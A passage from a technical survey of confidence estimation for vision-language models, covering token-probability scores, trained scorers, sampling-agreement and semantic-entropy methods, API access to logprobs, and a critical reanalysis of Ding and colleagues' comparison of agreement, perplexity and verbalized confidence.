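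The text-based corrections hardly helped. Token-SAR was worse than plain entropy on every dataset, and CCP was better only on AdVQA and took more than three times as long. VIG-TUQ improved on plain entropy by 0.019 to 0.042 and took about a third longer. The largest gain was on VQA-RAD, but that test set has only 500 questions, and the reported margin of error on each score there is 0.027. VIG-TUQ roughly matched or beat semantic entropy on three of the four datasets in less than a third of the time. Still, an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68 means roughly one pair in three is in the wrong order.

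VIG-TUQ's constants and attention layer have to be chosen using questions with known answers. Hoche and colleagues did this separately for each model and dataset, and report that 100 examples can be enough. When each model used the same settings across all four datasets, the method kept most of its advantage over token entropy. The average AUROC over the seven models was 0.632 for token entropy, 0.655 for VIG-TUQ with shared settings and 0.662 with separate ones. They did not test the shared settings on a fifth dataset.

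Two further experiments support the idea that some tokens matter more than others. Hoche and colleagues split the tokens of each answer into the half that depended more on the image and the half that depended less. The entropy of the more image-dependent half predicted correctness better. They also hid the tenth of the image that received the most attention from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and recomputed the token probabilities on VQA-RAD. The AUROC of the average token probability fell from 0.687 to 0.569, but only to 0.629 when they hid a random tenth.

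However, the formula corrects for language habit less than the blue orange example might suggest. The shares within an answer always add up to one, so an answer that ignores the image receives as much total weight as one that depends on it heavily. For a single-token answer, the share is always one and VIG-TUQ is the token entropy multiplied by a constant, so a confident "orange" would still look confident. The method mainly reduces the influence of filler words, so it can only help with answers of more than one token.

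### Training a scorer on internal states

Mushtaq and colleagues' method, HARMONY, replaces the fixed formula with a small trained network and leaves the LVLM unchanged. The network receives the question, the words of the answer, the probability of each token, and the LVLM's hidden states, which are the vectors its layers compute as it processes the text. These vectors combine information from the image and the words, so they may show that the LVLM is relying on one more than the other. The network is a version of VisualBERT, an older vision-language network, with 113 million trainable parameters. Mushtaq and colleagues train it on answers marked correct or incorrect to estimate whether a new answer is correct.

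They tested it on VizWiz and on A-OKVQA, whose questions require common sense and reasoning about an image. The comparison included two other trained scorers, one based on hidden states (MSF) and one on the answer text and token probabilities (LARS). These are the AUROCs, with the better of MSF and LARS in the columns marked "other trained":

| Model | A-OKVQA, length-normalized | A-OKVQA, other trained | A-OKVQA, HARMONY | VizWiz, length-normalized | VizWiz, other trained | VizWiz, HARMONY |
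|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

HARMONY improved on length-normalized confidence by 0.06 to 0.16. Its advantage over the best other trained scorer was at most 0.05, so much of the gain comes simply from training on labelled answers. The pattern was even clearer on PathVQA, a set of medical images, where length-normalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 for LLaVA-13B and all three trained scorers were between 0.965 and 0.973.

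In tests of LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, Mushtaq and colleagues also removed parts of the input to see which mattered. With only the question and answer text, the AUROC was 0.59. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.80, adding hidden states instead raised it to 0.81, and adding both raised it to 0.84. The two sources therefore overlap a good deal, but each contains some information the other lacks.

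VizWiz has many photographs that don't show what the question asks about, and LLaVA-7B sometimes answers confidently anyway. On VizWiz, MSF, which uses hidden states, clearly beat LARS, which uses probabilities, for three of the four models. This fits the idea that internal states can reveal when the image doesn't support an answer. But a trained scorer might also do well on VizWiz by learning to recognize unanswerable questions, without checking the particular answer.

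At run time, HARMONY adds only one pass through a network much smaller than the LVLM. Its need for labelled data is a greater drawback. In a test with LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, HARMONY needed at least 2,000 labelled answers to match length-normalized confidence, which needs none, and about 6,000 to outperform the other trained scorers. Its AUROC also fell as Mushtaq and colleagues mixed in more questions from OK-VQA, which it wasn't trained on, but stayed higher than that of the alternatives.

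### Which models return token probabilities

Sequence probability and perplexity require the probability of each token in the answer. Exact token entropy requires the whole distribution, so users can only approximate it when a service returns just the top few candidates. VIG-TUQ also requires attention weights, and HARMONY requires hidden states. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can get all of these. Users of commercial models can usually get logprobs at most, and the newest models from OpenAI and Google are less likely to provide them than earlier ones.

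According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released to developers on 3 September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. The 17 November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention logprobs. OpenAI still documents a setting that adds logprobs to a response, but it works only with some models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer reports that much of the GPT-5 series returns the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but that GPT-5.1 supplies some. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer got logprobs from both versions with reasoning switched off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed data format. That workaround isn't available for GPT-6.1 Sol because, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*, its reasoning can't be switched off.

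Google has also restricted access to token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Developers later reported, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the change was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

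The formal documentation, which is stronger evidence than a forum reply, has changed too. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* has a section on the log probabilities of output tokens. In the newer Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, the only setting left under the same heading is the random seed. It is less clear whether the older Gemini 2.5 models still return logprobs. One developer in the earlier thread reported that these models had also stopped returning them, but J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

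A user who wants a confidence signal from GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3 models therefore has to get it from the text of their answers.

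## Confidence from agreement among sampled answers

Answer-consistency confidence relies on the text of repeated answers, on the assumption that a model will repeat an answer it knows, while its guesses will vary.

### Agreement with a reference answer

Ding and colleagues compute the score as follows:

1. The model answers the question at temperature 0. This greedy answer is the reference, and the score measures confidence in it.
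2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1.
3. A small text model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, judges whether each sample means the same as the reference.
4. The score is the number of matching samples, from 0 to 10. A threshold fitted on separate questions turns it into "confident" or "unconfident".

If $r$ is the reference, $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)}$ are the samples, and $\equiv$ means "has the same meaning as", the score as a share is

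$$A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[y^{(k)} \equiv r]$$

Suppose we ask what a person in a photograph is sitting on, and the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.45, "couch" 0.45 and "bench" 0.10. The first two are tied, so assume the greedy answer is "sofa". Ten samples might contain "sofa" five times, "couch" four times and "bench" once. Nine of these match the greedy answer if the judge treats "sofa" and "couch" as the same, but only five match if we compare spellings.

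Welch and colleagues use a variant without a greedy answer. They draw ten samples, extract the final answer $a^{(k)}$ from each, and take the most common one, $A^*$, as the model's answer:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a^{(k)} = A^*]$$

Their prompts require a fixed answer format, so no judge model is needed. The OK-VQA prompt also asks for the "most common, canonical name", which should reduce synonyms.

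The majority answer may differ from the greedy one. If the probabilities were 0.40 for "sofa", 0.15 for "couch" and 0.45 for "bench", the greedy answer would be "bench", but a majority vote that grouped synonyms would usually give "sofa". The difference may matter little in practice for short, direct answers. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered without reasoning first, its majority and single answers differed in accuracy by no more than half a percentage point on all four datasets that Welch and colleagues tested.

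The majority score also tends to be higher. If a model is evenly split between two answers, an average of 5 in 10 samples will match a fixed reference, but an average of 6.2 will match the majority answer, because the majority is whichever answer comes up more often. A threshold fitted for one version is therefore unsuitable for the other.

### Semantic entropy

Neither score depends on how the non-matching samples are distributed. If five of ten samples match, the score is 0.5 whether the other five all give the same answer or five different ones. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues compute from groups of samples with the same meaning, differs between these two cases.

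The grouping relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It is a poodle" entails "it is a dog", but not the other way round. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other, so "poodle" and "dog" go in separate groups. A classifier trained to recognize entailment or a suitably prompted language model can check whether one answer entails another.

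The probability of a group $C$ is the total probability of all the answers in it, and semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} P(C \mid x)\,\log P(C \mid x), \qquad P(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x)$$

In the furniture example, the entropy of the three wordings is 0.95 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Grouping "sofa" with "couch" leaves two meanings with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats because most of the apparent uncertainty was about which word to use. The highest probability also rises, from 0.45 for a single wording to 0.90 for a meaning.

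A model has too many possible answers to list, so researchers estimate the group probabilities from samples. If token probabilities are available, they can add up the sequence probabilities of the distinct wordings in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. Once each of the three words has appeared in the samples, this gives exactly 0.90 and 0.10. Seifi and colleagues use length-normalized probabilities instead, which makes no difference to one-token answers but changes the weights of longer ones.

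Without token probabilities, each group's share of the samples serves as the estimate of its probability. This version, called discrete semantic entropy, is 0.33 if one sample in ten says "bench" and the rest share another meaning, and 0.50 if two say "bench". When five samples out of ten agree, the entropy is 0.69 if the other five share one meaning and 1.50 if they have five different meanings.

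Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not about any particular answer. In the example, it is 0.33 whether the user is shown "sofa" or "bench", whereas agreement with the shown answer would be about 0.9 for "sofa" and 0.1 for "bench". This is a minor problem if the shown answer is decoded greedily or nearly so, since it will usually belong to the largest group. Seifi and colleagues, for example, generate the answer at temperature 0.1 and compute the entropy from separate samples at temperature 1. The problem matters more if the shown answer is also sampled at temperature 1.

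### Kernel language entropy

Because the groups are all-or-nothing, semantic entropy treats "poodle" and "dog" as no more alike than "cat" and "dog". Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the groups with degrees of similarity. One version of their method works like this:

1. Each of the $N$ samples becomes a point in a network. The link between samples $i$ and $j$ has a weight $W_{ij}$. Seifi and colleagues set it to 2 if each sample entails the other, 1 if entailment holds in only one direction, and 0 if it holds in neither.
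2. The method computes the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the total weight of each sample's links.
3. It then computes the heat kernel, $K = e^{-tL}$. If we imagine placing heat on one sample and letting it spread along the links for a time $t$, the entries of $K$ show how much reaches each of the others.
4. It rescales $K$ so that every diagonal entry is $1/N$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the rescaled matrix then add up to one, like probabilities.
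5. The score is the entropy of those eigenvalues:

$$\text{KLE}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

If no samples are linked, all $N$ eigenvalues are equal and the entropy is at its maximum, $\log N$. Links concentrate the total in fewer eigenvalues, which lowers the entropy. With Seifi and colleagues' weights and their setting of $t = 0.3$, ten samples give these results:

| Ten samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
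|---|---|---|
| "dog" ten times | 0 | 0.15 |
| "dog" five times, "poodle" five times | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| "dog" five times, "cat" five times | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Ten unrelated answers | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy is the same in the two middle rows, but kernel language entropy is more than twice as high for answers split between "dog" and "cat" as for answers split between "dog" and "poodle". The lower score makes sense if either answer would count as correct, but it is less helpful if the question asks for the breed.

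Kernel language entropy doesn't use token probabilities, but it requires choosing a value for $t$. If $t$ is too large, heat spreads so far that a few links bring the entropy close to zero. Nikitin and colleagues suggest choosing $t$ with labelled questions. Without labels, they suggest adding links to an empty network one at a time and avoiding values of $t$ for which the entropy nears zero after only a few links. In Hoche and colleagues' comparison, kernel language entropy ranked answers slightly better than semantic entropy.

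### How agreement relates to token probability

Agreement and token probability are closely connected when the model answers directly. Suppose we sample at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens, and the judge makes no mistakes. Each sample is then a random draw from the model's own distribution over answers, $P(y \mid x)$. The chance that a sample matches the reference is the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) uses this total as the probability of a meaning. Averaging over $K$ samples doesn't change the expected value:

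$$\mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(y^{(k)} \equiv r) = \sum_{y \equiv r} P(y \mid x) = P(C_r \mid x)$$

where $C_r$ is the group that contains the reference. Expected agreement therefore equals the probability of the reference answer's meaning. In the furniture example it is 0.90, twice the probability of "sofa".

If an answer is one token long and has only one likely wording, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its meaning has the same probability as the token. Agreement among sampled answers is then a noisy estimate of a probability the model has already computed exactly, so sampling more answers adds no information.

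When an answer has several one-token wordings, a user with access to the probabilities may not need to sample. Adding the probabilities of "sofa" and "couch" gives 0.90 after a single pass through the model. This is impractical for sentences, which have too many possible wordings to list, so sampling is a reasonable way to estimate the total. Many VQA tests use very short answers, however. In Welch and colleagues' experiments, average answer length ranged from one to about four tokens.

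The equation describes what agreement measures, but high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. A model that gives a false answer a probability of 0.95 will repeat it in nearly all samples. Some methods change the image or reword the question between samples to expose such errors. The equation also does not apply to token probabilities computed after a chain of reasoning.

### The precision of ten samples

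If the reference answer's meaning has a probability $p$, the standard error of the agreement score is

$$\text{SE}_A = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

With ten samples and $p = 0.5$, the standard error is about 0.16, so scores of 3 or 7 out of 10 are not unusual. A score of 7 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Halving the error to 0.08 requires four times as many samples, or 40.

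This noise can misorder answers that exact probabilities would rank correctly. Suppose the true probability is 0.9 for one answer and 0.7 for another. With ten samples each, the second answer gets the higher score about 7% of the time, and the two are tied about 12% of the time.

Ties are most common at the top of the scale. An answer with a probability of 0.90 matches all ten samples 35% of the time. At 0.95 this rises to 60%, and at 0.99 to 90%. These answers then get the same score, even though a new sample is ten times as likely to differ at 0.90 as at 0.99. This is a serious limitation for a system that can tolerate few errors. Ties are especially common on multiple-choice questions, where the samples often all choose the same option.

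Semantic entropy has a related problem, since it can't account for meanings that never appear in the samples. In the furniture example, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten samples says "bench", in which case the estimated entropy is zero. Token probabilities don't help here, because the method adds up the probabilities of only the wordings it has sampled. For the discrete version, the estimate from ten samples averages 0.27, while the true value is 0.33.

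### Errors in judging meaning

A strict judge that treats "sofa" and "couch" as different answers reduces the expected agreement from 0.90 to 0.45. A lenient judge that treats "six flights" and "seven flights" as equivalent makes a guessing model look consistent. More samples don't fix either problem, because the same pairs of wordings recur and the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares a person's groupings of text answers with those made by a prompted language model, an entailment classifier, and a method based on the similarity of embeddings, which are vectors representing the answers' meaning. The language model and the classifier grouped two answers together only if each entailed the other. On several measures for which 1 is a perfect match, all three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89, and none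 was best on every measure.

The grouping can also depend on the order of the samples. The usual procedure is greedy, meaning it assigns each answer to a group in turn and doesn't revise earlier assignments. If the judge matches answer A with B and B with C but not A with C, the final groups depend on which answer came first.

Answers about images are also hard to judge because Ding and colleagues' judge and the larger one that Seifi and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are both text models that can't see the picture. "The man in red" and "the man on the left" may be the same person in one photograph and different people in another, so a judge can't tell from the words alone whether the answers agree. Seifi and colleagues avoid this problem on multiple-choice questions by grouping samples according to the option chosen. For other questions they use one judge throughout, and they note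 that its errors affect all their sampling methods and that they did not test alternatives.

### Sampling settings that hide disagreement

Agreement estimates the model's probabilities only if the samples come from its full distribution at temperature 1. Software often discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Seifi and colleagues sample at temperature 1 but with $k = 50$ and $p = 0.9$. With these settings, "bench" could never appear in the furniture example, because the probabilities of "sofa" and "couch" already add up to 0.9, so agreement would always be ten out of ten and semantic entropy zero.

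Lower temperatures have a similar effect. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "bench" falls from 10% to about 2%. Welch and colleagues use each model's recommended settings, which for Qwen3-VL-32B are a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. Suppose a model with these settings is choosing between two one-token answers, and the software applies the temperature before top-p, as is usual. If the model's original probability for one answer is about 73% or higher, top-p removes the other answer and all ten samples agree, so the score is the same at 73% as at 99.9%.

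Sampling with the recommended settings can still be useful because it shows how much answers would vary in normal use, and discarding very unlikely tokens can prevent nonsensical samples. But results from studies with different settings are not directly comparable, and a threshold of eight matches out of ten has to be refitted if the settings change.

### Cost and access

The table shows what each method needs with ten samples, including the answer that the system gives to the user:

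| Score | Answers generated | Judge calls | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability or perplexity | 1 | 0 | Required |
| Agreement with greedy answer | 11 | Up to 10 | Not required |
| Majority agreement, fixed format | 10 | 0 | Not required |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | Up to 90 | Required, except for the discrete version |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | Up to 90 | Not required |

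The figure of 90 comes from Seifi and colleagues' procedure, which may have to check entailment in both directions for all 45 pairs of samples. Their software merges identical answers first, so it often needs far fewer checks. The furniture example has only three distinct wordings, so it needs six. According to Nikitin and colleagues, the matrix calculations for kernel language entropy add almost nothing to the total computation.

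Welch and colleagues point out that the samples are independent, so a system with enough computing capacity can generate them at the same time. The user then doesn't have to wait ten times as long, but the system still has to generate all the tokens. The extra computation is small for one-word answers and much larger when each sample includes a long chain of reasoning.

Users can measure agreement even with models such as GPT-6 Astra that don't provide token probabilities. But GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either, so users can't request a greedy answer as a reference or make sure that samples come from the unmodified distribution. They can still measure majority agreement, which needs only repeated answers, but how often those answers agree depends partly on the provider's sampling settings.

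## A direct comparison on three models and three datasets

Ding and colleagues measured both signals on the same models and questions in a study published in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025. They conclude that agreement fits correctness best, but their results are less clear-cut, partly because of noise and partly because of what the match rate rewards.

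### Models, questions and signals

Ding and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and DeepSeek-VL2-16B. They drew 500 questions from Visual7W, which tests basic understanding of images, and 550 from MMMU Pro, a set of expert-written questions about images such as circuit diagrams and sheet music. They drew another 550 from Dyn-VQA, although the percentages they report for this set fit a total of 547.

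The models got 10 to 20% of the Dyn-VQA questions right. Ding and colleagues told them to rely on the image and their internal knowledge, but Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation with Dynamic VQA Dataset*, designed the set to require web searches. About 60% of its questions have answers that change over time, and the question writers were told to include concepts that had emerged in the previous six months. People who could search the web scored 55%.

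The researchers compared a perplexity threshold with agreement between the greedy answer and ten samples. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is less than a tenth the size of any of the LVLMs, judged agreement, and its mistakes affect only the agreement score. The paper doesn't report how many held-out questions the researchers used to fit the thresholds or how they marked answers as correct.

They also tested two basic forms of verbalized confidence. The model either added its verdict to the answer in one step, as in the rocket case, or took two steps and gave the verdict in a second turn.

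### Match rates in nine settings

The table shows the match rates. Ding and colleagues don't report the always-unsure baseline, so the baseline columns are calculated separately as one minus the accuracy they give for the answers each signal was used to judge.

| Model and dataset | Agreement | Baseline (calculated) | Perplexity | Baseline (calculated) | Verbalized, one step | Verbalized, two steps |
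|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, Dyn-VQA | 0.545 | 0.812 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.762 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Visual7W | 0.570 | 0.524 | 0.602 | 0.524 | 0.584 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MMMU Pro | 0.533 | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.591 | 0.491 | 0.561 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Dyn-VQA | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.900 | 0.534 | 0.247 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Visual7W | 0.708 | 0.580 | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.414 | 0.422 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMMU Pro | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.678 | 0.251 | 0.333 |
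| DeepSeek-VL2, Dyn-VQA | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.793 | 0.803 | 0.653 | 0.199 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, Visual7W | 0.646 | 0.526 | 0.628 | 0.522 | 0.282 | 0.478 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, MMMU Pro | 0.600 | 0.582 | 0.535 | 0.556 | 0.273 | 0.424 |

Agreement has the higher match rate in five settings and perplexity in four. Perplexity is ahead for Qwen2.5-VL on all three datasets and for LLaVA on MMMU Pro. In their summary, Ding and colleagues overlook the LLaVA result on MMMU Pro and put agreement ahead for both LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL2.

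The baseline matters more than this count, and on Visual7W both signals beat it for every model. Agreement marked 166 of LLaVA's 500 answers as confident, and 69% of those were correct, versus 42% of all its answers. The weakest result was on Qwen2.5-VL, where agreement marked 349 answers as confident but only 53% of those were correct. Perplexity marked 97 of the same model's answers as confident, and 70% of those were correct.

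On Dyn-VQA, neither signal beats the baseline for any model. Agreement has a match rate of 0.898 for LLaVA because it marks 540 of 547 answers as unconfident. For DeepSeek-VL2, it marks only two answers as confident, one right and one wrong, so its match rate equals the baseline.

The results on MMMU Pro are all close to the baseline or hard to interpret. Perplexity's lead for LLaVA depends on very few answers. Eight of the 15 answers that perplexity marked as confident were correct, compared with five of the 14 that agreement marked. For DeepSeek-VL2, only 31% of the answers that perplexity marked as confident were correct, below the model's overall accuracy of 44%.

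For Qwen2.5-VL, agreement and perplexity were scored on different sets of answers to the MMMU Pro questions, 51% correct for agreement and 41% correct for perplexity. Perplexity's match rate of 0.607 is 0.016 above the rate from marking every answer unconfident. Agreement's 0.533 is 0.020 above the rate from marking every answer confident, which is the better trivial rule for its set. Perplexity's apparent lead of seven points therefore comes from the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

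### Which differences are larger than the noise

With about 500 questions, a match rate depends partly on which questions happen to be included. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measures this variation with the same standard-error formula used for agreement scores, but with questions in place of samples. For a match rate of 0.6 on 550 questions, the standard error is 0.021. The standard error of the difference between two independent match rates is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, or about 0.03 here. A gap has to be nearly twice that, about 0.06, before chance is unlikely to explain it at the usual 95% level. A smaller gap is enough for match rates near 0.9, where the standard error is only 0.013.

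By this test, four of the nine gaps between agreement and perplexity are larger than the noise, and they are evenly split:

| Setting | Gap | Higher match rate | Same answers judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, Dyn-VQA | 0.247 | Perplexity | Nearly (18.8% and 19.9% correct) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MMMU Pro | 0.075 | Perplexity | No (51.3% and 40.9% correct) |
| DeepSeek-VL2, MMMU Pro | 0.066 | Agreement | No (41.8% and 44.4% correct) |
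| LLaVA-1.5, Dyn-VQA | 0.046 | Agreement | Probably (both 10.1% correct) |

The other five gaps are between 0.002 and 0.032. The smallest, for LLaVA on Visual7W, amounts to one question out of 500. Its direction may be wrong, because the match rate, overconfidence and conservativeness reported for perplexity in that setting add up to 0.99 instead of 1. Correcting the error could put perplexity ahead, which would make the overall count five to four in perplexity's favour.

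Both signals were tested on the same questions, so treating their match rates as independent isn't ideal. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which usually reduces the standard error of the gap. This requires the individual verdicts, but for LLaVA on Dyn-VQA the totals are enough to put an upper limit on that error. Seven answers counted as confident by agreement and 60 by perplexity, so the verdicts can differ on at most 67 questions. The standard error is then no more than 0.015, about a third of the gap.

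Agreement has a second source of noise, because another ten samples might give a different verdict. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends averaging over repeated runs to reduce this noise. In its example, a coding test with 164 questions, averaging reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4% to between 1% and 2%.

### What the match rate hides on Dyn-VQA

The two most reliable gaps are both on Dyn-VQA, where marking every answer as unconfident would have done at least as well as either signal. The signals could still be informative. To check, we can convert the reported percentages back into counts to see how often the confident answers were correct, and we can calculate an AUROC by treating each verdict as a score with only two values.

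| Model and signal | Marked confident | Correct among these | Correct among the rest | AUROC of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, agreement | 294 | 25% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, perplexity | 61 | 46% | 17% | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5, agreement | 7 | 43% | 10% | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5, perplexity | 60 | 28% | 8% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, agreement | 2 | 50% | 20% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, perplexity | 57 | 46% | 17% | 0.59 |

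For all three models, answers classed as confident by perplexity were about three times as likely to be correct as those classed as unconfident. But fewer than half of the confident answers were correct, so perplexity's match rate is below the baseline.

The order of the two signals also reverses between match rate and AUROC for every model. For Qwen2.5-VL, perplexity's match rate is 0.25 higher than agreement's, but agreement has a slightly higher AUROC. For LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL2, agreement has the higher match rate, but its verdicts are almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

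These AUROCs measure yes-or-no verdicts at a single threshold, and the full scores could rank answers better or worse. For example, if LLaVA's correct answers tend to have four matching samples and its wrong ones two, agreement would rank them well, even though a threshold of eight would mark nearly all of them as unconfident. Ding and colleagues list the restriction to yes-or-no confidence as a limitation of their study.

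The result for Qwen2.5-VL is also puzzling, because a threshold chosen to maximize the match rate shouldn't mark 294 answers as confident when three-quarters of them are wrong. The held-out questions may have been unrepresentative, or many wrong answers may have matched all ten samples, so that no threshold could have excluded them without excluding every answer. Ding and colleagues observe that Qwen2.5-VL tends to repeat its wrong answers. They tried to counter this by rewording the question, adding noise to the image and comparing answers across models.

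### Verbalized confidence and its errors

Perplexity has a higher match rate than both forms of verbalized confidence in all nine settings. Agreement also outperforms both forms for LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL2, but for Qwen2.5-VL at least one verbalized form outperforms agreement on every dataset.

Most of the errors in verbalized confidence are overconfident. In the two-step form, Qwen2.5-VL called a wrong answer certain on 43% of the Visual7W questions and a correct answer uncertain on 2%. DeepSeek-VL2 called one answer uncertain in each dataset, so its match rate was nearly equal to its accuracy.

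Ding and colleagues suggest that the model treats its own first answer as evidence that it can answer the question. This fits the results for Qwen2.5-VL on Dyn-VQA, where overconfidence was 14% with the one-step form and 67% with the two-step form. But asking for confidence in the same step can make the answer less accurate. DeepSeek-VL2's accuracy on Visual7W was 48% when it only had to answer and 18% when it also had to state its confidence.

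The wording of the second question also has a large effect. When told that their answer seemed wrong, all three models called at least 93% of their answers uncertain on every dataset, and LLaVA-1.5 called every Dyn-VQA answer uncertain. Ding and colleagues took this prompt from *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced the match rate and its two companion measures. In that study of text models, the prompt made LLaMA2 call 97% of its answers uncertain on one dataset and 98% on another. Its match rates of 0.693 and 0.869 were both slightly below the always-unsure baseline.

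Verbalized confidence had no fitted threshold in this comparison, which explains some of the other two signals' advantage over it. Ding and colleagues also asked the models for a probability between 0 and 1 and fitted a threshold to that. For LLaVA on Visual7W, this raised the two-step match rate from 0.422 to 0.614, still well below the 0.706 for perplexity. For DeepSeek-VL2 on MMMU Pro, the rate reached 0.522, close to perplexity's 0.535.

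Even with a ranking measure, which avoids this problem, the gap between stated and internal confidence can be large. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small models on 3,800 predictions from photographs with six kinds of degradation. Qwen2-VL-2B always stated the same confidence, which gave no information about its errors, while token probabilities reached an AUROC of up to 0.99. On severely underexposed photographs, however, accuracy collapsed and neither signal responded.

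### Vision-language models against their text-only counterparts

Dyn-VQA has a text version of each question. For example, "How many humans have landed on this planet?", asked with a picture of Mars, becomes "How many humans have landed on Mars?" Ding and colleagues gave the image version to the LVLMs and the text version to their text-only counterparts. They report that both signals matched correctness better in the LVLMs than in the text-only models.

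Their table for this comparison swaps most of the LLaVA and DeepSeek results, as the accuracies in their main results show. Each result below is listed under the model whose accuracy it matches or nearly matches. The baselines are again calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Signal and model pair | LVLM match rate | LVLM baseline | Text model match rate | Text model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
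| Agreement, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5 | 0.545 | 0.812 | 0.720 | 0.700 |
| Agreement, LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna-1.5 | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| Agreement, DeepSeek-VL2 and DeepSeek-MoE | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.545 | 0.704 |
| Perplexity, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.731 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity, LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna-1.5 | 0.852 | 0.900 | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| Perplexity, DeepSeek-VL2 and DeepSeek-MoE | 0.793 | 0.803 | 0.684 | 0.702 |

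The LVLM has the higher match rate in five of the six pairs. The exception is agreement for Qwen, where the text model's rate is 0.175 higher. But the LVLMs were less accurate in every pair, and lower accuracy raises the match rate of any signal that marks most answers as unconfident. For example, LLaVA's match rate for perplexity is 0.110 higher than Vicuna's, and its baseline is 0.112 higher.

Only DeepSeek's agreement result clearly favours the LVLM once we allow for the baseline. DeepSeek-MoE often repeated its wrong answers, which put it 0.159 below its baseline, while DeepSeek-VL2 was level with its own. For Qwen, the comparison favours the text model, which beat its baseline on both signals. Of the answers that perplexity marked as confident, 55 of 81 were correct for the text model and 28 of 61 for Qwen2.5-VL.

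Ding and colleagues suggest that LVLMs become less confident when combining image and text because they are aware of their difficulty in doing so. They tested this by giving the same LVLM different versions of each question and measuring its one-step verbalized confidence. When they gave Qwen2.5-VL the text version instead of the image version, its match rate fell from 0.762 to 0.700. Its accuracy rose from 18.5% to 25.2%, which lowers the baseline by 0.067, about as much as the match rate fell. DeepSeek-VL2 showed the same pattern, so awareness isn't needed to explain the difference.

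The result on a third version, which had the question printed inside the image, is harder to explain by accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL got 22.3% of these questions right, between its scores on the other two versions, but its match rate fell to 0.578 because it called far fewer answers uncertain. So the format of a question can change a model's stated confidence much more than it changes the model's accuracy. Ding and colleagues did not repeat this test with perplexity or agreement.

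### How far the results extend

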